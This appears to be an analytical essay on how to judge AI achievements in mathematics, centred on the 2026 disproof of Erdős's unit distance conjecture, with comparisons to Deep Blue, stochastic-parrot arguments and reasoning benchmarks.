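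These claims also have different consequences. If a team of experts could have found the proof in a month, the model may still be as good as that team. If last year's model could have found it, AI can do this kind of work, but the new model may not be an advance. The result is weak evidence of what AI can do by itself only if people supplied the decisive ideas. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 drew all of these claims, and the evidence about each is unusually good.

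### Erdős's question about distances

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős saw that a grid can have more of these pairs when its points are closer together, because a circle of radius one around a point can then pass through many others. In a 16-by-16 grid with spacing 1, a point has at most four neighbours at distance one, and the grid has 480 pairs. With spacing 1/5 a point can have 12 such neighbours, because 3² + 4² = 5², and the total rises to 976. With spacing 1/√65 it can have 16, but the total falls to 912 because more of those neighbours would lie outside the grid. The last two totals come from Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*.

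For large n, the best spacing gives about n^(1+c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved that the total can't exceed a constant times n^(4/3), and nobody has lowered that exponent since. OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is positive and stays fixed as n grows.

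Its main idea came from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers. You can treat the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The squared distance from the origin, a² + b², equals (a + bi)(a − bi), so you can count the grid points on a circle by counting the ways to factor its squared radius like this. The prime 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 splits into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Each prime that splits gives a choice of factor, and different choices lead to different points on the same circle. To get more neighbours, Erdős had to multiply more of these primes together. That made the circle larger compared with the grid spacing, so he needed a larger grid.

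The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. In a larger system, one prime can split into many factors to choose from. The system's numbers form a grid in a space of many dimensions, and the construction projects part of that grid onto the plane so that the chosen pairs end up one unit apart. As the number of dimensions increases, the number of points and the number of neighbours per point both grow exponentially, so the number of neighbours per point is a fixed power of the number of points. Points are usually spread more thinly in larger number systems, which would cancel the gain, but a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich gives an infinite sequence of systems in which this thinning stays limited. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a short version of the proof that needs only one splitting prime,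 such as 101.

### What people had tried

Noga Alon of Princeton thinks it fair to say that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982, and later $500. According to Thomas Bloom, most of the effort probably went into proving Erdős right. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who had thought about the problem a little, writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Mathematicians had evidence for the conjecture besides Erdős's authority, since Alon and two colleagues had proved in 2023 that it holds for almost every other way of defining distance in the plane.

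At least one person, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, did look for a counterexample. He followed a suggestion from Boris Alexeev and tried to build one from a varying family of number systems, limiting their degree, which determines the number of dimensions. He thought of letting the degree grow, but found that "very scary" because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. He made no progress and stopped.

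Will Sawin of Princeton explains why the approach that worked looked unpromising. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one larger number system and use more and more of its points. This gives the same bound as Erdős's whichever system you pick, so nothing suggests that a larger system would help, let alone an endless sequence of them. The improvement appears only if you fix the size of the region and let the degree of the number system grow.

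Bloom says that to find the construction, a mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number systems were worth exploring, and know enough number theory to see that existing theorems would complete the argument. Tsimerman seems to have briefly met most of these conditions. His account is good evidence that the idea was within human reach, and it is also evidence that an expert could have the idea and sensibly decide it wasn't worth pursuing.

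### Why "could have" needs a time and a cost

With unlimited time, a person could find a proof of any provable theorem by writing out every possible proof in order of length and checking each one. "People could have solved it" is therefore true of every problem that AI has solved with a proof, and no evidence can count against it until the speaker specifies which people, how much time and what cost.

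Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard comes close to doing this. She believes that the nine experts who wrote the *Remarks* would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one and they had spent about as long on it as they did studying the model's proof. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI had given its model the problem only about two weeks before, so Wood is talking about at most two weeks of work by the group.

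Her estimate is plausible, but the team she imagines has two advantages that nobody had in April. Its members know to look for a counterexample, and several are number theorists, who would not normally be drawn to a geometry problem. Wood herself says that without the model's proof there was no particular reason to bring such a group together. OpenAI's staff had asked the model only whether Erdős was right. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, noted that most of its recorded reasoning went into looking for a counterexample, so it had settled on that direction without being told.

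Gowers suggests a way to measure how much such advice helps, which is to describe a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert could do without k yes-or-no hints by trying all 2ᵏ combinations, so Gowers proposes a measure such as 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time the expert needs once given the hints. "Look for a counterexample" is formally one yes-or-no hint, but he would count it as more because almost everyone expected the opposite. Sawin's later hint was to let the degree grow while keeping the primes small.

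Gowers guesses that the full set of hints would be fairly short. He thinks an expert would need many more hints to reach Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof for Erdős's related question about how few different distances n points can determine. He admits that this is speculation, but if he is right, people missed a proof that needed fewer hints than one they found, so a short list of hints doesn't mean people will find a proof soon.

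In *Understanding LLM math capabilities via search*, Rybin estimates that the model's successful attempt cost between $100 and $540, assuming that its full reasoning was 20 times as long as the 120-page summary OpenAI published. According to Understanding AI, a chart from OpenAI shows the model solving the problem about half the time at the largest budget. If Rybin's figure applies to attempts of that size, a solution would cost between $200 and $1,080 on average, not counting OpenAI's attempts at other Erdős problems. Nine experts working for two weeks would cost far more, even if Wood is right that they would have succeeded.

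A real attempt by a person is better evidence than an estimate. For the Riemann hypothesis, the closest thing to one is the draft that Masullo wrote without AI. It takes a different route from Alpöge and Claude's proof, and Zvi reports that Masullo says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If Masullo repairs it unaided, he will have shown that a person could prove the hypothesis and how long it took. Until then, the draft shows only that somebody was trying, which was also true of the unit distance problem for 80 years. For comparison, the timeline in Alpöge's letter about the proof covers 41 days, from October 6 to November 16, 2026. Keeping Masullo's attempt separate from AI is also getting harder, since readers have already used AI models to look for errors in it.

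### What people did with the idea

People quickly improved on the unit distance result once they knew the idea behind it. The model's proof gave no value for δ, and the simplified version in the *Remarks* gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) sharpened every step and raised δ to 0.014. Even that is small, since n^0.014 is only about 1.2 when n is a million.

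Emmerich (2026) then treated the choice of primes in Sawin's argument as an optimisation problem in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*. Emmerich, who is not a specialist in algebraic number theory, reached 0.0152 with a program that ran for less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer. A larger set of primes gave 0.031, and by June other people were reporting values above 0.036. But a table of records called *Erdős unit distance exponent* lists one improvement, to about 0.034 on May 22, as unverified and as a hybrid of human work and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

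Alpöge later found a one-page elementary argument that refutes the original 1946 form of the conjecture. Lean Reservoir lists a formal proof of this refutation. The argument's bound exceeds n^(1+C/log log n) for every constant C but doesn't reach a fixed power such as n^1.014. This short proof is the best evidence so far that people could have disproved at least this version decades ago, but Alpöge already knew the conjecture was false when he wrote it.

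Quanta Magazine reports that the approach also worked on other problems, some within days. One was the sum-product conjecture. It states that for any set of n numbers, at least one of two collections, the sums of pairs or the products of pairs, must have nearly n² different members. Before the end of May, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) built counterexamples from number systems of growing degree in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, though the conjecture may still hold for whole numbers. They write that the unit distance result inspired them to try. In June, *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* (2026) applied related ideas to another question in the same area.

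This speed supports Wood's estimate of what experts can do once they know where to look. It also suggests that not knowing where to look had been their main obstacle.

### Hoel's control experiment

Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, got the disproof from GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already on sale. Erik Hoel used this in The Intrinsic Perspective to object to OpenAI's implication that its unreleased model was a step up in ability. He argued that OpenAI needed a control, meaning evidence that earlier models could not do the same thing. Without one, the result might show only that someone had finally used a capable model to try a neglected approach and paid for a long search.

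Hoel read Ma's transcript and thought the hints were minimal. Ma told the model that a disproof was already known, asked it for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to expand one of them. Hoel compared the new model to Dumbo, the cartoon elephant who believes he needs a magic feather to fly. The hints were the feather in this comparison, and a great deal of money had gone into a model whose main advance, as far as anyone could tell, was that it didn't need them.

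Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, replied that the new model matters because it makes such discoveries easier. Hoel only paraphrases this reply, but it is a claim about how often a model succeeds with a given amount of computing, so one success by an older model doesn't refute it. OpenAI had measured its new model's success rate with several amounts of computing, and you would need the same measurements for GPT-5.5 Pro to compare the two.

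Telling a model that a solution exists also helps more than it might seem to. Without that information, the model has to decide when to stop, and each failed idea is a reason to give up rather than try another. This may be why GPT-5.2 did badly when Barreto and Price called a problem unsolved. Ma's prompt also revealed that the conjecture was false, since it mentioned a known disproof.

Suppose an older model looks for a counterexample in 5% of its attempts and finds one in 20% of those. It will succeed in 1% of attempts on its own and in 20% when told to look for a counterexample. A new model that succeeds in 50% of attempts without being told would be 50 times as reliable, even though the older one can clearly find counterexamples too.

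Hoel answers that anyone could automate the hint by telling a model that every open problem has been solved. He has a point. You wouldn't know whether to tell the model there was a proof or a disproof, but you could try both for twice the money. You would also get many false proofs of false statements, and somebody would have to check them.

A fair version of his experiment would fix a list of problems in advance and give the older and newer models the same prompts, tools and budget, with several attempts at each problem. The list should include unsolved problems, because organisers who know an answer can give it away in how they word the question. For the solved problems, both models must have finished training before the solutions came out, and neither should have web access. If the success rates are close, attention explains most of the reported result. If the newer model is far ahead,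 it has a new ability, or at least needs far fewer resources to do what the older model could.

Adamczewski and Bloom's August trial met several of these conditions, and only GPT-6 Astra solved anything. That favours Brown's view, but the model's two successes are too few to measure the gap.

Some later evidence supports Hoel. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes running an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the unit distance problem after OpenAI's result was public, with internet access turned off. After 15 rounds of exploration, the model wrote a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. But it had help from a *harness*, software that organises a model's work. The harness generates many strategies in parallel, has other copies of the model criticise them, and carries the surviving ideas and objections into the next round. On 300 research-level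 theorems from computer science, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30.3% alone and 54.0% with the harness. According to OpenAI (2026), its model had no such harness for the unit distance problem. A comparison of two models therefore has to hold the harness fixed as well.

Hoel's objection concerns the difference between two models, and he calls the disproof itself historic. His objection doesn't support the claim that AI can't do research mathematics. If a model already on sale could disprove a famous conjecture, AI was more capable that spring than most people had noticed. Gowers had seen signs of this. The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* reports that the public model significantly improved a bound in number theory for him in under two hours, and that he said his own mathematical contribution was zero.

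Hoel also asked why, if so little stood in the way, many more problems weren't being solved already. Many more were being solved by October, but that doesn't settle the argument, because by then OpenAI had both a stronger model and a list of about 4,000 problems to try it on.

### The same control for Claude Mythos Preview

Hoel had a similar complaint about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic's leading example involved a previously unknown software flaw, but it turned out that existing models could reproduce the example if they searched thoroughly enough. Hoel thought Mythos was probably a real advance. But few people had ever spent much money looking for such flaws, so he couldn't separate the model's ability from the resources Anthropic had put behind it.

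It helps to apply the control separately to finding flaws and exploiting them. Finding a flaw means noticing a mistake somewhere in a large body of code, while exploiting it means turning the mistake into a working attack. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

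Attention could explain much of the success at finding flaws, because a patient search with an older model can cover a lot of code. But a fair test should make the older model search all of it. Showing it the file that contains the flaw is a hint, like telling it that a conjecture is false, and hides the false alarms it might raise in other files. Attention is a weaker explanation for the jump in exploiting flaws, since a model that has already been shown the flaw doesn't need to search for it. Epoch AI's figure also indicates when other models could have done it, since models on the earlier trend would have reached that level around November.

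### Grading AI's contribution

Disputes about credit are easier to settle with grades than with a yes or no. A result is *AI-discovered* if a model supplied the decisive ideas and the argument, while people chose the problem, wrote the prompt and checked the answer. It is *AI co-developed* if the proof depends on ideas from both. It is *AI-assisted* if people had the decisive ideas and the model helped with tasks such as searching the literature or proving a routine step. A reader can choose a grade by considering how much of the proof would remain without the model's ideas, and how much would remain without the ideas people added after setting the problem.

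The disproof of the sum-product conjecture is AI-assisted. Bloom and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on and took one short lemma from it, which replaced a more complicated published result. Without the model, their proof would be slightly less tidy. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) is at least co-developed. The plan was to adapt a known construction to the kind of number systems used in the unit distance proof, but the paper's acknowledgments credit the decisive new idea entirely to GPT-5.6 Pro. That idea improved an exponent from 4/5 to the best possible 2/3.

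An AI model discovered the unit distance result. Lijie Chen ran the model at OpenAI, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then improved the writing with the help of Codex, another OpenAI tool. Bloom says people also improved the proof significantly, but it was already complete and valid, so the discovery is still the model's.

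Outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, so they had to rely on OpenAI for the claim that nobody had guided it. Ma's transcript and Google's run both suggest that a model can reach this proof without a person supplying the number theory. These reproductions support OpenAI's claim that its model worked alone, although they weaken the company's claim to a new ability.

People supplied ideas in the sense that the model drew on their published work. One step resembles an argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already constructed suitable sequences of number systems for another purpose. Wood complains that the model's paper left out closely related work, and that a human author who knowingly left it out would be guilty of malpractice. This is a fair objection to how the paper assigns credit, but it doesn't lower the grade, because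 mathematicians also build on earlier papers, and nobody had successfully applied these to Erdős's question.

If Alpöge's description is accurate, he and Claude developed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis together. In the letter, which Zvi quotes, he says he had been combining two ideas in a simplified version of the problem and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line."

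Alpöge's example involves Stepanov's older proof of a version of the hypothesis for systems built from polynomials. That proof uses repeated zeros, which you can detect by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Claude proposed imitating the repetition with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum of length X, it suggested a chain of length √X. Alpöge thought this one line would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and he says there were tens of such moments.

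Without Claude's ideas, there would be only a toy version and a promising direction, but Claude needed Alpöge's ideas for the setting in which its own worked. Gary Marcus was therefore right to point out the human guidance, but that guidance doesn't make the proof human work. Some credit may also belong elsewhere, since Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6.

The account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. He has a professional reason to praise the model and a personal reason to claim the proof for himself, so it is hard to guess which way he might exaggerate. Dated transcripts would be better evidence. A stronger test would be to give Claude the problem without his guidance, and to give number theorists his guidance without Claude. Researchers could still run the first half with a version of Claude trained before November,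 but the second half would need number theorists who have not studied the proof.

Most of OpenAI's papers from October 2026 are AI-discovered, since nearly all of them took only one prompt. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and decided what to publish, but choosing a problem doesn't solve it. Each paper still needs its own grade. OpenAI's theorem about the zeta function's zeros was an exception to the standard procedure, so readers would need to know what people did differently before grading it.

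## Judging the claim that it is only search, memory or statistics

A critic may accept that a model found a proof by itself but object that it only searched through possibilities, repeated what it had read, or predicted likely words. The critic is inferring what the system can't do from how it works, so they have to name a task at which the method should fail.

A system that only searches should fail when there are too many possibilities to try, or when it can't tell whether it is getting closer to a solution. A system that only remembers should fail on questions unlike any it has seen. A system that relies on statistical associations should make mistakes when the right answer is unusual, or when the task needs a long chain of exact steps.

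### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Deep Blue considered its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each line of play with an *evaluation function*, which weighed more than 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. It then chose the move that left it best off against the strongest replies. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe the machine they built at IBM in *Deep Blue*. The machine had 480 chess chips, and in its longer searches during the 1997 match it examined an average of 126 million positions per second, with a peak of 330 million. In three minutes it could search every line about 12 moves deep, counting each player's moves separately, and it followed some lines further.

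Many people called Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov brute force. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a sceptical article from 1997, emphasises that the machine's creators had gone to extraordinary lengths since 1985 to make it fast. Other critics pointed to its memory. A commentary in the Washington Examiner called Deep Blue a "brute" that stored every opening from every recorded grandmaster game. When Kasparov played an opening in the wrong order, the program took advantage immediately. But the same commentary described Game Two as unlike any game seen before, which stored openings can't explain.

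"Brute force" fairly describes the scale of Deep Blue's search, but the program skipped most of the possible sequences of moves. A chess position typically offers about 35 legal moves, so there are about 35¹², or 3 × 10¹⁸, sequences of 12 moves. At its average speed, Deep Blue could examine about 2 × 10¹⁰ positions in three minutes, or roughly one for every 150 million sequences. It reached that depth by using *alpha-beta search*. Once the program found a reply that made a move worse than one it had already examined, it could ignore all the other replies to that move. If the program always looks at the best moves first, this cuts the total to about 2 × 35⁶, or 4 billion.

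Deep Blue's builders also put a great deal of chess knowledge into it. After it lost in 1996, Campbell and colleagues decided that its search was good enough and spent most of their time on a new evaluation function. The designers' slides for Hot Chips, a computer chip conference, include the line "Chip speed is secondary". But the team also more than doubled the number of chips, so we can't tell from the 1997 victory whether knowledge or speed was responsible.

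### McDermott's reply

In 1996 Drew McDermott, who had once complained about programmers labelling part of a program "UNDERSTAND", told his students that computers would not challenge the best chess players for many years. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), he admitted that he had been wrong. He agreed with the critics that Deep Blue was at most "a little bit" intelligent, because it was so narrow. It couldn't recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won.

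He rejected the argument that Deep Blue had no intelligence at all because it searched "blindly". Any real explanation of intelligence, he wrote, must break it down into smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent. An intelligent computer would look just as blind to anyone who examined its calculations one at a time, so finding blind steps doesn't show whether a machine is intelligent.

When people told McDermott that grandmasters don't examine 200 million sequences a second, he asked how they knew. They usually answered that grandmasters aren't aware of doing so, but people are unaware of most of what goes on in their minds. McDermott thought that grandmasters probably did work differently from Deep Blue, perhaps by comparing the position with 10,000 others they had studied. We call it insight when the right position occurs to a person, though we would see a computer work through all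 10,000 comparisons to find it.

This removes a bad reason for denying that a machine is intelligent, but it doesn't show that the machine is intelligent. McDermott added that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had used almost the same comparison a year earlier to argue that the machine bypassed thinking, so the comparison can't settle the dispute. An airplane can fly but can't land on a branch as a bird can, so each machine's abilities need to be checked separately.

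The critics were right that Deep Blue's ability would not transfer to other tasks, and this limit followed from its mechanism. The evaluation function was part of the chips, and Campbell and colleagues explain that they could not add even one new chess feature to it. The machine therefore couldn't play checkers. The cause was the built-in chess knowledge, not the use of search. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero combined search with an evaluation that it learned by playing against itself, and the same method produced superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go.

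### Stochastic parrots

The best-known version of the argument about language models comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Most of the paper concerns the problems with building ever larger models, such as their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from their training text. The phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance) comes from a shorter passage about meaning. There they argue that a language model stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using the probabilities of different combinations, without reference to what the words mean. In their view, the output seems coherent because readers supply the meaning.

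Bender's (2026) encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* maintains this position. She writes that modern chatbots are more complex than ELIZA but "at a fundamental level" still only manipulate linguistic form. In her account, people make sense of a sentence by imagining what its author wanted to convey, so fluent text leads them to imagine a mind that isn't there. Bender also criticises companies for inferring general "capabilities" from scores on a limited set of questions. She argues that without a theory of how a system arrives at its answers, nobody has shown that it is reasoning. She wants people to test such systems severely before using them. Much of the article concerns hidden labour, accountability and the concentration of power, and those criticisms would still apply however capable the models became.

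Her account of how readers are fooled fits ELIZA well, but not a computer-checked proof. A person may read sense into a vague reply, whereas Lean's kernel accepts a step only if it follows the rules. The kernel itself only manipulates symbols, so even if a language model only manipulates form, that is no reason to think it can't prove theorems.

Bender is right to object when someone goes from a score on olympiad problems to a claim about reasoning in general. But "the model proved this theorem" is not an extrapolation. Her demand for a theory also applies to critics who say that a system can't acquire an ability by manipulating form. They need to explain why it can't. Saying that the model outputs likely words isn't enough, because developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers. After that training, the likely words are no longer simply the ones that people would probably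 have written.

*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), an earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, did name some failures. It imagined an octopus that learns to imitate two people's messages by listening in on their cable, but has no useful reply when one of them asks how to fight off a bear with sticks. In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave OpenAI's GPT-2 model the bear question and the words "Three plus five equals". It did badly on both, and they argued that the sum was beyond any model trained purely on text. GPT-3, which came out the same year and was also trained only on text, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Bender and Koller could no longer use simple addition as evidence, though they could still say that GPT-3 didn't know what the numbers meant.

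### Multiplying large numbers

Long multiplication is a good test of whether a model has learned a procedure, because the same few rules work for numbers of any length. *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on it. GPT-4 got 59% of the answers right when multiplying two three-digit numbers, 4% for two four-digit numbers and none for two five-digit numbers. The paper also reports that GPT-3, after extensive extra training on multiplication, was almost perfect at the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones.

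The models often got the first and last digits of a product right and the middle ones wrong. You can find the last digit from the last digits of the two numbers, and often guess the first from their first digits, but the middle digits depend on all the digits of both numbers. The models were also more likely to answer correctly when the training data contained parts of the calculation. The researchers concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations they had seen, and that any small errors would compound as problems grew.

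GPT-4's multiplication scores support the view that it had not learned a general procedure, at least not one it could carry out without writing down the steps. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16. If GPT-4 had known the procedure and made independent slips, its score of 59% on three-digit numbers would imply about 94% accuracy per product. It should then have scored about 39% on four-digit numbers and 23% on five-digit ones. It actually scored 4% and zero, which is too low for occasional slips alone to explain.

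But *transformers*, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, can overcome this limit with different training, without a change to their basic design. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber taught GPT-2 Small, a much smaller and older transformer than GPT-4, to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. They first trained it to write out the intermediate steps, then gradually removed the steps from the training examples. With ordinary training, it had not got past four digits.

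Current models can also write and run a program that multiplies exactly, which is all a user needs. A critic who wants to know whether the model itself can follow the procedure should test it without tools but still let it write out its working, since people use paper for long multiplication.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They tested the models on four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small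 boat, with restrictions on who can be left together.

On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, and beyond a certain size both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Even giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. The researchers took these results as a sign that such models face fundamental barriers to reasoning that works on problems of any size.

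In his reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen argued that the test was at fault. The models were bound to fail some of the River Crossing puzzles because those puzzles had no solution. He also argued that the models had run out of space to write all the moves for large towers, and reported that several could write a program that generated the moves for 15 disks. He later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained errors. He was right about the impossible puzzles, but lack of space is at best part of the explanation. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for ten disks takes about 10,000 tokens, and the models were already failing at ten disks with a limit of 64,000.

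Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in Spain repeated parts of the study in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they removed the impossible puzzles, models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs of people. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work through it a few moves at a time. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better at knowing* reports that the team saw the early stopping as a learned strategy for when a model is not making progress. That is plausible, and stopping is better than inventing an answer. But the Tower of Hanoi has a simple method that always works, so a model that stops early has still failed.

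In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues describe how language models solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their harness prompted for one move at a time and had several copies of the model vote on it. The models were following a method in their instructions, so this tested execution rather than discovery. But in Apple's study, models that were given the method had failed to execute it. Apple's researchers had found a real weakness of those models working alone, but not a fundamental barrier. Research mathematics also needs long chains of correct steps, without a known method to follow. The October 2026 paper on the zeros of the zeta function, which has a Lean proof, runs to 199 pages, according to Leech and colleagues.

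### Altered questions

You can separate memory from a skill that transfers by keeping the procedure the same and changing the familiar details. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, did this with several tasks, including addition in base nine, where you carry at nine instead of ten. In ordinary arithmetic 27 + 62 is 89, but in base nine it is 100. Anyone who understands carrying can adapt. GPT-4 was nearly perfect in base ten and much worse in base nine, though still far better than chance. Some of the skill transferred and some depended on the familiar form of the question, so neither "it only memorised" nor "it understands addition" fits the result. People also make more mistakes in base nine, so they should take the same test for comparison.

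Another way to test the claim is to check whether a model's proofs follow the ones it has read. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by the earlier results each proof cites. If the models were reciting Euclid, whose text is very widely available, their citations should match his closely. But the AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled the human proofs. This difference persisted across prompts and was more likely to appear in the more complex propositions. The models may all have learned their approach from later textbooks, so the study is better evidence against recitation of Euclid than against memory in general.

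### Unfamiliar puzzles and easy questions

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a harder test for a system that only remembers. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules vary between puzzles, so remembering old answers shouldn't be enough. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* notes that the released version scored lower than the preview. A reported score should therefore include the exact model and the amount of computing used.

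The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has since produced two successors. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra has now scored 95.8%. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal by trial and error. People could solve every game, while the leading models at the time scored under 1%. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, a result ARC Prize verified. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Zvi Mowshowitz gives these figures in posts from that month.

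Only the standard score allows a fair comparison with Claude, while the 100% shows what Astra can do when people build suitable software around it. Developers may well have trained their models on similar puzzles, and Chollet has always said that enough practice can produce a high score. Such training would explain why scores on each new version of the test started near zero. It would not mean that the models remembered the answers, because they still had to work out rules for games they hadn't practised. The results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models can only repeat what they have seen, but they don't show how much practice a model needs with a new kind of task, compared with a person.

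Models that solve these games still fail at some tasks people find trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions. One question was how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

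Part of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The researchers also chose questions that would make a failure surprising, so the scores don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Even so, the result matters to anyone who needs every answer to be right. It matters less in mathematics, where Lean can check a hundred proofs and find the one that is correct.

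The errors seem to come mainly from how the models take in pictures, rather than from a general inability to reason. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. If the models could not reason, more of the failures should have come from the text questions.

### Beating the best Go programs

A program can play better than any human and still have a weakness that an amateur can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat it. Its main trick was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo didn't respond until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine,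 a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

KataGo had learned mostly from games against itself, in which threatened rings of this kind were presumably rare. Its failure is therefore what you would expect if its judgement depended on the positions it had practised, and searching ahead didn't prevent the failure. Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences against such attacks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), but newly trained attackers beat all of them.

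These games show that KataGo had not mastered every kind of position in Go. It could still be better than people in ordinary games, where opponents don't know the trick. People have blind spots too, but strong human players can see the ring trick coming and usually learn from a single defeat. For a system whose opponents will look for its weaknesses, such as one that guards a computer network, a test like this is more informative than its average score.

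### Whether the October proofs contain new ideas

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. Critics who accept this may say instead that the model searched through combinations of known techniques until one worked. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* includes an email in which the computer scientist Cal Newport makes this case about the unit distance result. Newport described the model's work as patient, systematic exploration and quoted Thomas Bloom, who had credited the model with superhuman patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

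In August 2026, in *Two critical updates re*, Marcus suggested two limits on such a system. He wondered whether OpenAI had merely found problems that suit a technique of searching and verifying. He also took up Tao's distinction between solving problems and building theories, and said there was no evidence that the new model could build theories. The October release weakened his first suggestion because it covered so many areas of mathematics. To defend it, Marcus would have to say which problems don't suit the technique. Testing the second requires a different sort of evidence, from people who can recognise a new idea.

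Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, found one of his own techniques in two of the October proofs. The technique replaces a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. OpenAI's model had used it on two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions "deeply creative". Since the technique was his, Sauer was unusually well placed to notice that the model had borrowed it, and he was impressed by where the model had used it.

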